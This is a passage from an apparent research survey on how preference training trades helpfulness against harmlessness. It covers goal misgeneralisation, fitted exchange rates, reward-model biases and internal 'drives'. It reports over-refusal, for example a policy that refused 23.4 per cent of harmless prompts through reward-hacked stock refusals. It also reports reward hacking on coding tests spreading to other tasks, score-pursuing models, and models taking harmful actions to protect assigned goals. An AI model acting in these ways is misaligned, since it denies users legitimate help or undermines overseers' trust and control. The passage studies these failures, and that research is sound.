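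A simpler case is the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the training rewards. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates training levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a substitute and those that do not. Its agents did well on most of the latter. Where they failed to pursue the true goal, they could still competently pursue the substitute, although training had never rewarded it.

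All of these are small agents in simple games. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about harm before its preference training begins, which might help it to generalise as the developer intended. The evidence from language models is mixed. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, its output was "What's 6?", as if a question had to come before the answer. However, Gopher learned from examples in its prompt rather than through changes to its parameters.

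Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. It was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but they describe its behaviour as fitting the goal of being informative even when that is harmful. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a later experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models trained to exploit coding tests went on to misbehave in unrelated safety tasks. Training can evidently affect a language model's behaviour far from the training prompts. But none of these cases directly tested the third premise, which would require varying how much helpfulness and harm were at stake in conflicts left out of training.

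### Which examples teach a trade-off

If both objectives prefer the same response, so does every weighted sum of them with positive weights. Such an example can teach a policy what a good response looks like, but only examples in which the objectives disagree contain information about the exchange rate between them.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, experimented with a version of DPO for two objectives. Labelled pairs supply the preference for helpfulness, and a separate reward model supplies the preference for the second objective. The developer sets the balance with a weight, w, on helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez sorted the pairs labelled for both objectives by whether the objectives agreed on the better response. They then retrained only the second objective's reward model, on the agreeing pairs, the conflicting pairs or both, and left the helpfulness pairs unchanged.

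The second objectives in this experiment were verbosity and instruction-following, not harmlessness. For verbosity, Llama 2 7B learned to give shorter replies. Tsoi and Dönmez sorted the verbosity pairs as though longer replies were better, so their "non-conflict" set contains the pairs in which brevity conflicts with helpfulness. The table describes the pairs by their relation to brevity. The starting model scored 0.621 for helpfulness and 0.420 for verbosity, where a lower verbosity score means more concise replies.

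| Pairs used for the second reward model | Helpfulness, w = 0.1 | Verbosity, w = 0.1 | Helpfulness, w = 0.8 | Verbosity, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more helpful reply is longer (conflict) | 0.581 | 0.305 | 0.670 | 0.462 |
| The more helpful reply is shorter (agreement) | 0.691 | 0.419 | 0.701 | 0.518 |
| Both kinds | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.693 | 0.518 |

When the policy was trained on conflicting pairs, a low weight w gave short, less helpful replies and a high w gave longer, more helpful ones. When it was trained on agreeing pairs, it was about equally helpful at either weight and hardly ever more concise than the starting model. Training on both kinds gave results like those from conflicting pairs alone, as expected, since 77 per cent of the pairs conflicted.

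This pattern did not hold when Tsoi and Dönmez limited training examples to 512 tokens instead of 2,048. Models trained on the agreeing pairs then wrote replies of about 600 to 750 words, compared with 174 for the starting model, and their replies were less helpful than the starting model's at every weight.

For instruction-following, only the conflicting pairs came close to producing a trade-off. At w = 0.2, training on these pairs alone raised the instruction-following score from 0.509 to 0.522 and left helpfulness almost unchanged, whereas training on both kinds of pair lowered instruction-following to 0.463. But training on conflicting pairs alone also produced much shorter replies (270 words against 738), and long, repetitive replies tended to score low on this dataset, so the difference may have little to do with conflict.

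Tsoi and Dönmez call the results suggestive rather than causal, because they trained each model only once and the sets of pairs differed in size and composition. The test prompts also came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that a policy needs conflicting examples to learn a trade-off, but gives no evidence about how far that trade-off extends. This is a concern for data like Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which may teach a policy to tell ordinary requests from obvious attacks but not how to handle requests that lie between them.

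### A model in which trade-offs follow the rewards

Brennan, Lo and Zhao offer a more optimistic account, at least for situations that recur. They borrow a model from evolutionary economics in which an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct, and only agents that took the rewarded action are copied into the next generation. The model makes three assumptions:

- Each generation faces a situation and a rewarded action drawn at random, with probabilities that never change.
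- All copies of the agent face the same situation and the same rewarded action. Those that took the other action leave no copies.
- There are so many copies that the share taking each action is exact.

Suppose humans reward the task 80 per cent of the time, and a share f of the copies does the task. The population's long-run growth rate is then

0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f) + a constant,

which is highest at f = 0.8. A single copy would do better by always choosing the task, since it would be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 68. But a population in which every copy did so would die out the first time humans rewarded the rule.

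The humans' reward frequencies are unknown in advance, so Brennan and colleagues consider a policy that learns them by counting. If it has met a situation n times and humans rewarded the task k times, it does the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). They prove that this probability converges to the true frequency in every situation, so the policy learns a trade-off where humans are divided, and its probability of breaking the rule falls towards zero where they never reward the task.

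They contrast the counting policy with one that compares the value of the task with the seriousness of the violation, using fixed weights. If the task is valuable enough, the weighted policy will almost certainly break any rule, just as enough helpfulness can offset any harm under a weighted sum. The counting policy ignores the task's value, so a more valuable task doesn't make it more likely to break a rule.

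The convergence result gives the third premise less support than it may seem to. A policy that counts how often humans reward an action will naturally come to match that frequency if the frequency stays constant and the situation keeps recurring. In a situation it has never met, it does the task half the time. Brennan and colleagues also describe a policy that averages over similar situations, which can stay cautious in a new one if it draws mainly on cases where humans never rewarded the task. But the model does not explain how an agent learns which situations are similar, which is the main uncertainty about new conflicts.

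Their experiments with small neural networks show how much this matters. The networks received two numbers, the value of the task and the seriousness of the violation, which ranged from 0.25 to 3 in training. Humans never rewarded the task when the seriousness was 2 or more. Brennan and colleagues then held the seriousness at 2.5 and raised the value of the task to 6, twice the highest value in training. These are the probabilities that each learner broke the rule:

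| Learner | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Linear policy with weights fitted to the rewards | 99.9% |
| Policy that averages over similar situations | 12% |
| Network trained to predict which action humans reward | 8–9% |
| The same kind of network, also told when the seriousness is 2 or more | 43% |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 69–83% |

The most worrying networks are those trained with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more probable. They followed the rule every time within the range of values seen in training, so testing them only within that range would have suggested a strict limit on harm. Extra information about where the rule applied made the prediction network worse, which shows that a clearer signal does not always generalise better. These networks are tiny, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence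 about language models.

### Later training that rewards only the task

After a model has learned a trade-off, it may also go through further training that rewards only task completion. Suppose the counting policy has met a situation 100 times and humans rewarded following the rule every time. If later training always rewards completing the task instead, the policy's probability of breaking the rule after n more encounters is (n + 1)/(n + 102). This reaches one half when n is 100, the same number of examples that taught it to follow the rule.

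Violations begin much sooner. At first, the probability of a violation at the nth encounter is roughly n/100. These probabilities add up to about n²/200 over n encounters, so the chance of getting through all of them without a violation is about e^(−n²/200). A first violation becomes more likely than not after only 12 encounters. With 1,000 earlier examples instead of 100, this takes 37 encounters. If many copies of the model run at once, the first violation by any of them comes even sooner.

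Even this resistance depends on how much of its earlier training the policy retains. A policy that moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome will choose the task more often than not after at most 7 encounters, however long its earlier training lasted. The networks behaved similarly. After 21 task-only encounters per situation, a network that predicted the rewarded action and kept replaying its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time. Networks of the same kind that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation.

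Language-model developers could mix older safety data into later training, which is roughly equivalent to replay. They could also use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the version that had learned the trade-off. Brennan and colleagues expect a stronger penalty to give more protection but have not tested this. They also propose an experiment that would raise the value of breaking a rule above the range an open-weight language model saw in training, then train the model only on the task. No one has run this experiment yet, so how well these results apply to language models remains open.

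### Three learners told about new weights

The evidence so far does not settle what a policy learns when it makes the right choices in training. A thought experiment helps separate three possibilities. Suppose a developer trains a model with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, then swaps the weights and uses the prompt to tell the model about the swap, with no further training. On the harmful training prompt, which offers (1, 0) or (0, 1), the original weights favour refusing and the new ones favour the full answer.

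| What the model learned | Harmful training prompt | New conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate drives to help and to avoid harm | Still refuses | Keeps the old exchange rate |
| To pursue the training score | Gives the full answer, if it believes the message | Applies the new weights |
| Habits tied to particular contexts | Still refuses | Depends on which familiar prompt the new one resembles |

A model with separate drives would ignore the message because the weights shaped its drives but are not among its goals. The carry-over argument assumes this kind of model. One reason to expect training to produce it is that a drive to avoid harm is useful on a very wide range of prompts, so training would reinforce it often. One reason to doubt this is that real scorers reward things other than help and safety, such as the disclaimers and smiley faces that one summed reward encouraged. A model with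 drives only to help and avoid harm would miss some of that reward, and training would favour a model that earned it.

The score-pursuing model would have no exchange rate of its own. It would follow whatever formula it thought was in use, whether a sum, a product or a gate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such a model is plausible because its goal is simple, applies in every context and needs no further reasoning about why reward is useful. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also provides some direct evidence. It reports that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model increasingly followed hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions. Models that had already had safety training also reasoned more about reward when given further capabilities training, although the researchers did not study this in depth.

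That evidence is about training for capabilities and may not apply to training on helpfulness and harmlessness scores. *Physics of RL* notes that a model can learn to earn high reward without having any concept of reward, and in the extreme case could memorise a good action for every training environment, though researchers have seen reasoning about reward emerge in practice. Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that score-pursuing models will arise.

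The third learner has only habits, and its extreme form is a memorised table of good actions. Redwood Research takes seriously the possibility that a model has a "kludge" of many motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour, rather than any single goal. Many models also give inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same dual-use request, as a model with only habits might. The main argument against this view is that a model needs a great many narrow habits to handle the variety of prompts it receives, whereas one general disposition could be enough. It is also hard to explain why bad behaviour spreads from coding tests to unrelated tasks if every habit applies only in its own context.

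The experiment would be difficult to run because a model that had learned to do what developers ask might treat the message as an instruction and change its answers without caring about the score. To check for this, researchers could, for example, tell the model that the scorer now favours helpfulness while the developer still wants caution. They would also have to vary the stakes and the wording in new conflicts, because a model with drives and a model with habits would both keep refusing the familiar prompt.

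A model that didn't change its answers might still be pursuing the score. Redwood Research, discussing similar tests, points out that a model may doubt what developers say about its training, and that training it on such tests could teach it to doubt them more. Real models may also combine all three kinds of learning, with a general reluctance to cause harm, some attention to what scores well and many habits. Their answers could then shift part of the way towards the new weights, and by different amounts for different kinds of harm.

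## Trade-offs measured in trained language models

Researchers can measure how a model trades one objective against another without first determining what kind of learner training produced. They give the model many choices with different stakes, then estimate the weights that best explain its decisions. This technique is standard in research on how people choose between options with several attributes.

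### Fitting weights to a model's choices

Suppose a model chooses between responses A and B many times. Let Δh be A's lead over B in helpfulness, and Δs its lead in harmlessness. Logistic regression assumes that

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = u × Δh + v × Δs + c

and finds the u, v and c that make the observed choices most probable. The constant c absorbs any general tendency to pick the option labelled A. The ratio v/u is the exchange rate, in points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness. Before fitting, the researcher sets some choices aside, and afterwards checks whether the formula predicts them. Otherwise a formula with enough adjustable numbers could match the choices by accident.

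If training reached the optimum of a weighted sum, the policy's log odds are the reference model's log odds plus (a × Δh + b × Δs)/β. When the reference model favours neither response, the regression gives u = a/β and v = b/β. The regression therefore recovers the ratio of the written weights, a/b, but it can't distinguish doubling both weights from halving β.

The reference model's existing preferences distort the result. Suppose both written weights are 0.5, β is 0.1, and the reference model's log odds already rise by 2 for each point of harmlessness. The regression then gives u = 5 and v = 7, an exchange rate of 1.4 instead of the 1 set by the rule. Researchers would have to subtract the reference model's log odds before fitting to isolate what training added. Researchers studying finished models usually can't do this because the developer has not released the reference model.

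### What a good additive fit leaves open

A formula is additive if a change in one score has the same effect whatever the other score is. When an additive formula predicts held-out choices well, both scores clearly matter to the model's choices, and the fitted formula shows roughly how much each counts. This accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model follows a weighted sum, because other rules also look nearly additive.

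Suppose a policy's log odds follow one of the rules below exactly, and the helpfulness and harmlessness of its options vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting weighted sum would still explain most of the variation in the log odds:

| Rule the policy follows | Variation that a weighted sum explains |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100% |
| Product | 86% |
| Minimum | 75% |
| Gate at s = 0.5 | 65% |

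Held-out choices from the same range would give the same percentages. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to compare the sum with alternative rules, or focus on cases where the rules give different results.

Choices without probabilities contain even less information. A policy that always picks the response with the larger product h × s also always picks the one with the larger sum log h + log s. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish the two rules, and whether the policy looks additive depends on the scale the researcher uses for h and s.

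An additive trade-off can come from training on a weighted sum of rewards or from constrained training, since both lead to a fixed exchange rate. The starting model may already have had one. The additive fit doesn't describe the network's internal computation.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested for additivity in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In each conflict, the model had to either do something harmful or give up a goal. They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They used the answers to build a scale of importance for goals and a scale of severity for harms. The scales agreed with 99 per cent of the comparisons between goals and 98 per cent of those between harms.

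A weighted sum of the two scales predicted the model's log odds of choosing harm, explaining over half of the variation in held-out cases. This is a more demanding test than an ordinary fit, because the questions used to build the scales never set a goal against a harm. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe.

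As the table shows, the share explained would not by itself exclude a product, a minimum or a gate. Jaipersaud and Creager also studied the model without altering it, so their result describes a trade-off but does not connect it to a rule in training.

### Weights instilled by fine-tuning

To test whether training passes on particular weights, researchers need to know those weights in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision; Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height.

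The procedure had four steps:

1. For each character, draw five weights at random between −100 and 100.
2. Create 50 pairs of options. For each option, multiply the normalised attributes by the weights and add the results.
3. Fine-tune the model on all 5,000 pairs, with the higher-scoring option as the correct answer. The weights themselves never appear in the text.
4. Give the model 50 new pairs for each character and estimate its weights from its choices by logistic regression.

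The estimated weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the target weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. So fine-tuning a model on choices made by a weighted sum can teach it the weights, at least for new options in a familiar kind of decision.

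The match was imperfect. Squaring the correlations shows that they account for 71 and 76 per cent of the variation in the weights. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, because each set of five weights was estimated from only 50 choices. Plunkett and colleagues think the departures from the targets could also plausibly reflect the models' earlier common-sense biases, such as the assumption that people want more space.

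Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness differs from this experiment in important ways. Plunkett and colleagues showed the model the right choice each time, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the responses the policy produces. The prompt also gave the condo's attributes as numbers, while a policy has to estimate how much harm a response might do.

The experiment also does not test new conflicts. Every character had different weights, so no common trade-off could have extended to an unfamiliar decision. Plunkett and colleagues later introduced 100 new characters, but used them to study the preferences the models already had.

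When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the fine-tuned models reported weights that correlated with those estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports were nearly unrelated to the same estimates, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. Training on examples of correct reports raised the fine-tuned models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. Asking a model about its trade-offs can therefore give a rough answer, but it is unclear whether the model inspects its own processing to produce that answer.

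### Three goals in polite speech

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used fitted weights to track a trade-off during training. They borrowed a task that Yoon and colleagues had designed for people. In the task, someone has made something, such as a cake or a poem, and asks for an opinion. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as a rating from 1 to 5 stars. The model then picks one of eight remarks (four descriptions and their negations).

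The fitted formula gives each remark a total utility,

U = w_inf × U_inf + w_soc × U_soc + w_pre × U_pre,

and makes its probability proportional to e^(αU), where a larger α means more consistent choices. The three parts are:

- Informational utility (U_inf), the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating from the remark.
- Social utility (U_soc), the rating the listener would expect after hearing the remark. Flattering remarks score higher.
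- Presentational utility (U_pre), the logarithm of the probability that the listener would credit the speaker with a certain balance of honesty and kindness. That balance is a further number, φ, which is 1 for a speaker who wants to seem purely informative and 0 for one who wants to seem purely kind.

The third part explains why people hedge. When Yoon and colleagues asked people to be both informative and kind, participants tended to describe a one-star cake indirectly, for example as "not amazing". The remark conveys some of the bad news and makes the speaker seem considerate.

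For each language model, Murthy and colleagues counted how often it chose each remark at each rating. They also asked it yes-or-no questions about what the remarks could literally mean. From these data they estimated the three weights, as well as φ and α. On held-out data from commercial models, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn values. The estimates are evidently informative, but random values are a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show that the models add the utilities rather than combine them in some other way.

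Instructions changed the weights considerably. A prompt to be informative rather than make someone feel good raised the informational weight, and the opposite prompt lowered it. The models responded more strongly than people given the same goals. A small reasoning budget also raised φ by about 0.2 when the prompt gave no goal. A fitted trade-off therefore describes a model in a particular setting, so researchers comparing training methods have to keep the prompts and reasoning budget the same.

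Murthy and colleagues then ran eight training configurations, one for each combination of two starting models, two datasets and two algorithms. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the other was UltraFeedback, a synthetic set with more emphasis on following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. Each run consisted of one pass of supervised training on the preferred responses, then one pass of DPO or PPO, during which the team estimated the weights at regular intervals.

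The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. The policies may have come close to their final trade-offs early, but a flat curve does not prove that training reached its optimum. If trade-offs form as early in constrained training, the early values of the Lagrange multiplier may influence the policy more than their short duration would suggest.

The starting model mattered more than the dataset or the algorithm. Qwen ended with a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama under both algorithms and on both datasets. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and a lower social weight than HH-RLHF. The algorithm mainly affected φ, which ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs. With DPO, φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen, while Llama kept a more even balance.

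The design may understate the effect of the data. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the dataset could affect them only through the supervised examples and the prompts. ArmoRM's training data also included parts of both datasets, and Murthy and colleagues suggest this may be why PPO and DPO differed so little. The developers had already post-trained both starting models, so the advantage of the "base model" includes the effects of earlier preference training as well as pretraining.

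### Values that come with the starting model

A starting model can affect the trained policy in two ways. It serves as the reference model, so its preferences remain in the policy's log odds. Developers also often build reward models from language models of the same kind, and the reward models can inherit preferences from them.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the second route in ten leading public reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one favoured "Freedom". The same developer trained both models on the same preference data.

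In 27 positively framed versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed in 27 negatively framed versions, which asked for things like "the worst thing ever". The difference was medium-sized. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave these words before any instruction training.

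They also trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through. Around 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after that many. A clear gap also remained in a public pair of models trained on over 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

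Two developers could therefore reward different behaviour even if they used the same comparisons and the same written weights. If someone later fitted weights to the two policies' choices, the developers would appear to have used different combination rules.

It is less clear how much this matters for harm. The experiments used one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues accept that RLHF works well for avoiding harmful content. They also measured reward models' scores but did not train policies on them. Still, together with the polite-speech results, their findings are a good reason to compare a policy with the model it started from before attributing its trade-offs to a training rule.

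### From forced choices to open-ended behaviour

Much of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. A model might behave differently when it writes open-ended answers, or when someone asks about its values in general.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' stated priorities with their choices in a benchmark of 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system discovers that another has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The team linked each action to some of 16 values, drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values over the other action's values, and the team used these results to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

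The stated ranking came from asking each model which of two values was more important. It correlated negatively with the ranking based on the model's choices, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models that have since been superseded. For both models, privacy was 14th in the stated ranking but first in the ranking based on choices. The choices were also more consistent across contexts than the stated preferences were across wordings.

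An Elo ranking gives the average order of the values over a set of dilemmas, but not the exchange rates between them, such as how large a benefit would outweigh a small breach of privacy. A model that ranks privacy first could be applying a strict rule or giving privacy a moderate weight.

Part of the gap between statements and choices may also come from forcing the model to answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and added two answers, "equal preference" and "depends". In the questions about values, the models gave a neutral answer between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. When the team left out the neutral answers and ranked stated values using the rest, the rankings matched the forced choices much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

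When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models made so few decisive choices. Weights fitted by logistic regression to forced choices have the same problem, since they give an exchange rate even for a model that would have given a neutral answer if allowed.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and tested it on the dilemmas again. This did not reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further from theirs. Plunkett and colleagues found better agreement between reports and choices, but they asked about specific attributes of one decision, which is a much easier question than how important justice is in general.

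Reasoning about values before answering doesn't reliably help models follow the values they endorse either. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of ten values their advice to a user should encourage or discourage, then had them write the advice. Agreement between the models' answers and the values in their advice was 0.44 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3. When the models had to reason in four steps before replying, agreement fell in three of the four models, for example from 0.453 to 0.415 in GPT-4o, and rose slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the mismatch may be labelling error, because the values in the advice were labelled by another language model, whose agreement with human labels was substantial but not perfect.

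Jaipersaud and Creager looked more closely at how forced choices relate to actions. They split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

harmful-action rate = (share of responses that resolve the conflict) × (share of those that choose harm).

A model could choose harm in 4 per cent of runs because it always reaches a decision and refuses 96 per cent of the time, or because it reaches a decision in only 5 per cent of runs and chooses harm in 80 per cent of those. In the simulated work environments, low rates came mostly from runs that ended in neither harm nor refusal, so it would be wrong to infer from them that the model gave heavy weight to avoiding harm.

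Fictional background also made the model more likely to refuse, but it largely preserved the order of the conflicts from least to most risky. Having to act through a software tool led to more harmful actions than replying in free text. The model acted harmfully less often when it had to discover more for itself. When the model first chose by a single token and then acted, the choice predicted the action almost perfectly.

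A change of setting that shifted the log odds of every conflict by the same amount would change only the constant c in the regression, not the exchange rate. A preserved order is a weaker result than a uniform shift, but it suggests that simple choices can still be useful for comparing two training rules, even where they give very inaccurate estimates of how often a model will do harm.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

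Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it could in principle recover the reward a policy learned to pursue, without assuming a particular formula in advance. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models trained with RLHF. For each prompt, they sampled one response from the trained policy and four from the model it started from. They then trained a separate network to score the trained policy's response above the other four.

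A perfect scorer of this kind returns the log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt. If the policy is optimal, this equals the training reward divided by β, plus another constant. Researchers with access to both models' probabilities could calculate the log-ratio directly, but the network can estimate it, up to a constant, from the models' responses alone.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two ranked 84 to 88 per cent of response pairs the same way. GPT-4 preferred responses from new policies trained on the recovered rewards to those from the original policies 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

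The distributions did not match as closely. In a comparison with other methods, a policy trained on the recovered reward achieved about 94 per cent of the original's gain in reward, but its KL divergence from the original was 0.024, still about half the starting model's 0.046. PoEM's composed policies had a similar weakness when trained with DPO.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same policy. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as an unknown constant added to every reward for a prompt. A more serious problem is that the recovered reward is a single number for each response, which doesn't show how the developer calculated it. In the filing-cabinet example, rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0 could come from a minimum, a gate or a scorer that directly rewards partial answers.

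To identify the rule, researchers would have to score many responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then see how the recovered reward varies with both. This is the same regression problem as before, so they could again mistake a product for a sum. Two rewards can also agree on every training prompt but differ on a new one, as in the earlier example of the sum policy and the threshold policy. If training stopped short of its optimum, the method recovers a reward for which the policy's behaviour is optimal, not the reward the developer used.

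Even so, recovered rewards can reveal mistakes that a two-score regression would miss. Beigi and colleagues split the reward of an over-cautious policy into many features and looked for those that were unusually strong in responses they had identified as reward hacking. They found 19, including stock refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. After further training with a penalty on these features, the policy refused 8.2 per cent of harmless prompts, down from 23.4 per cent, and 91.2 per cent of harmful ones, up from 89.8 per cent.

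Much of that policy's caution was therefore a preference for certain phrases. A very high weight on harmlessness in a regression on helpfulness and harmlessness would have described the policy's choices correctly but explained them incorrectly.

### Varying only the combination rule

None of these experiments trained copies of one model separately under a sum, a constraint and a minimum and then compared the copies on new conflicts. Murthy and colleagues mention multi-objective and constraint-based training only as possible future work. Researchers could extend the experiment proposed earlier for a sum and a product by also training copies under a constraint and a minimum.

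The theory predicts how strongly each trained policy in such an experiment should favour the safer of two equally helpful responses. In this example, the responses have a harmlessness of 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The table gives the predicted factor for each policy, relative to the reference model. The constrained run ends with λ = 3, and its update divides by 1 + λ, as in Safe RLHF.

| Training rule | Both responses very helpful (h = 0.9) | Both nearly useless (h = 0.1) |
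|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 20 | 20 |
| Constraint | 90 | 90 |
| Minimum | 400 | 1 |

The copy trained on the minimum should be easy to recognise, because harmlessness stops mattering when both responses are useless. The copy trained with the constraint should look exactly like one trained on a sum with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the experiment would need another copy trained on that sum. Any reliable difference between these two copies would have to come from the course of training, not from the final rule.

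Each rule would also need several runs, since PoEM's repeated runs on the same reward produced different results. If the three patterns appeared on prompts like those used in training but not on prompts involving kinds of harm that training left out, the policies would have learned their rules only for the kinds of cases where training had rewarded them.

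## Whether the network holds separate drives that are weighed

The fourth premise of the carry-over argument is that the network has one drive to help and another to avoid harm, and weighs them against each other. A weighted sum can predict a policy's choices accurately even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the sum's terms, so to test the premise, researchers have to change parts of the network and see how its choices change.

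### What separate drives would look like

A language model's internal state at each token consists of long lists of numbers called activations. The model could represent a drive as a *neuron*, which is one entry in such a list, or as a *direction*, which is a fixed pattern of change across many entries.

A component that carries a drive should cause the corresponding behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adding a direction to the activations, which tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, from removing it, which tests whether it is necessary. The component should also be selective. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures this by how stable a component's effect is across contexts and how much else it disturbs. For example, strengthening a drive to avoid harm should make a model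 more careful about weapons, fraud and medicines without making its recipes worse.

Finally, if the drives are separate, the effects of removing them should add. Let L be the log odds that the policy answers a request instead of refusing. Suppose L is 1 in the intact network, −1 without the helping component and 4 without the harm-avoiding component. The first removal changes L by −2 and the second by +3, so removing both should give 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. A very different result would mean that the effect of removing one component depends on whether the other is present. Earlier work on combining directions often assumed that they are "isolated and stackable", according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026).

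This test requires log odds, but most experiments report percentages. If the log odds of refusal start at 3 and each of two removals lowers them by 2, the refusal rate falls from 95 to 73 per cent after either removal and to 27 per cent after both. Each removal alone lowers the rate by 22 points and the two together lower it by 68, even though their effects add exactly in log odds.

Components that serve both objectives would be evidence against separate drives, and so would a gate. With a gate, the network might first classify the filing cabinet request as theft or not, and estimate how useful an answer would be only if it is not theft. Removing the usefulness estimate would then not affect its responses to requests it classified as theft.

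Two directions at right angles may also not be independent, because later layers may combine them non-linearly. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal involves families of directions. They had to consider both linear and non-linear effects to identify mechanisms that were really distinct.

### Additive choices without additive drives

Suppose a network trained on an equal-weight sum learns a single internal number for how good a reply is, equal to 0.5h + 0.5s. Its log odds follow the sum exactly, so a regression on its choices recovers the right weights. But it has no separate estimates of helpfulness and harm, and no component whose removal would make it less helpful without affecting its caution. PoEM's finding that trained policies vary in fewer directions than their rewards is compatible with this kind of merging.

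A gate can also produce a refusal rate that rises gradually with harm. Suppose a policy refuses whenever its estimate of harm exceeds a threshold, and the threshold varies with the wording of the request. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, the log odds of refusal across many wordings rise linearly with estimated harm, even though no individual decision involves weighing.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, and the scores for the next token are a nearly linear function of the final total. The last layers' contributions to those scores are therefore almost additive, whatever they represent. So evidence for the fourth premise has to show that the parts being added are a drive to help and a drive to avoid harm.

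Conversely, additive drives can produce abrupt behaviour. A model that always gives its most probable reply will switch from answering to refusing as soon as the weighted harm exceeds the weighted benefit. Anyone who saw only the replies might conclude that the model had a gate.

### Shared neurons in reward models

The most direct evidence on how the two objectives share a network comes from Tanwar and Atanasova's 54 reward models, each of which learned from helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. These models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they are not policies.

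The mixed models lost much of what the single-objective models had learned. Tanwar and Atanasova measured *retention*, the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one single-objective model got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests, but only about 0.25 on several adversarial sets, where the worse reply can look more helpful. The measure is strict because when the single-objective models disagree about which of two replies is better, one of them must be right, so a mixed model that sided with either at random would retain only half of those cases.

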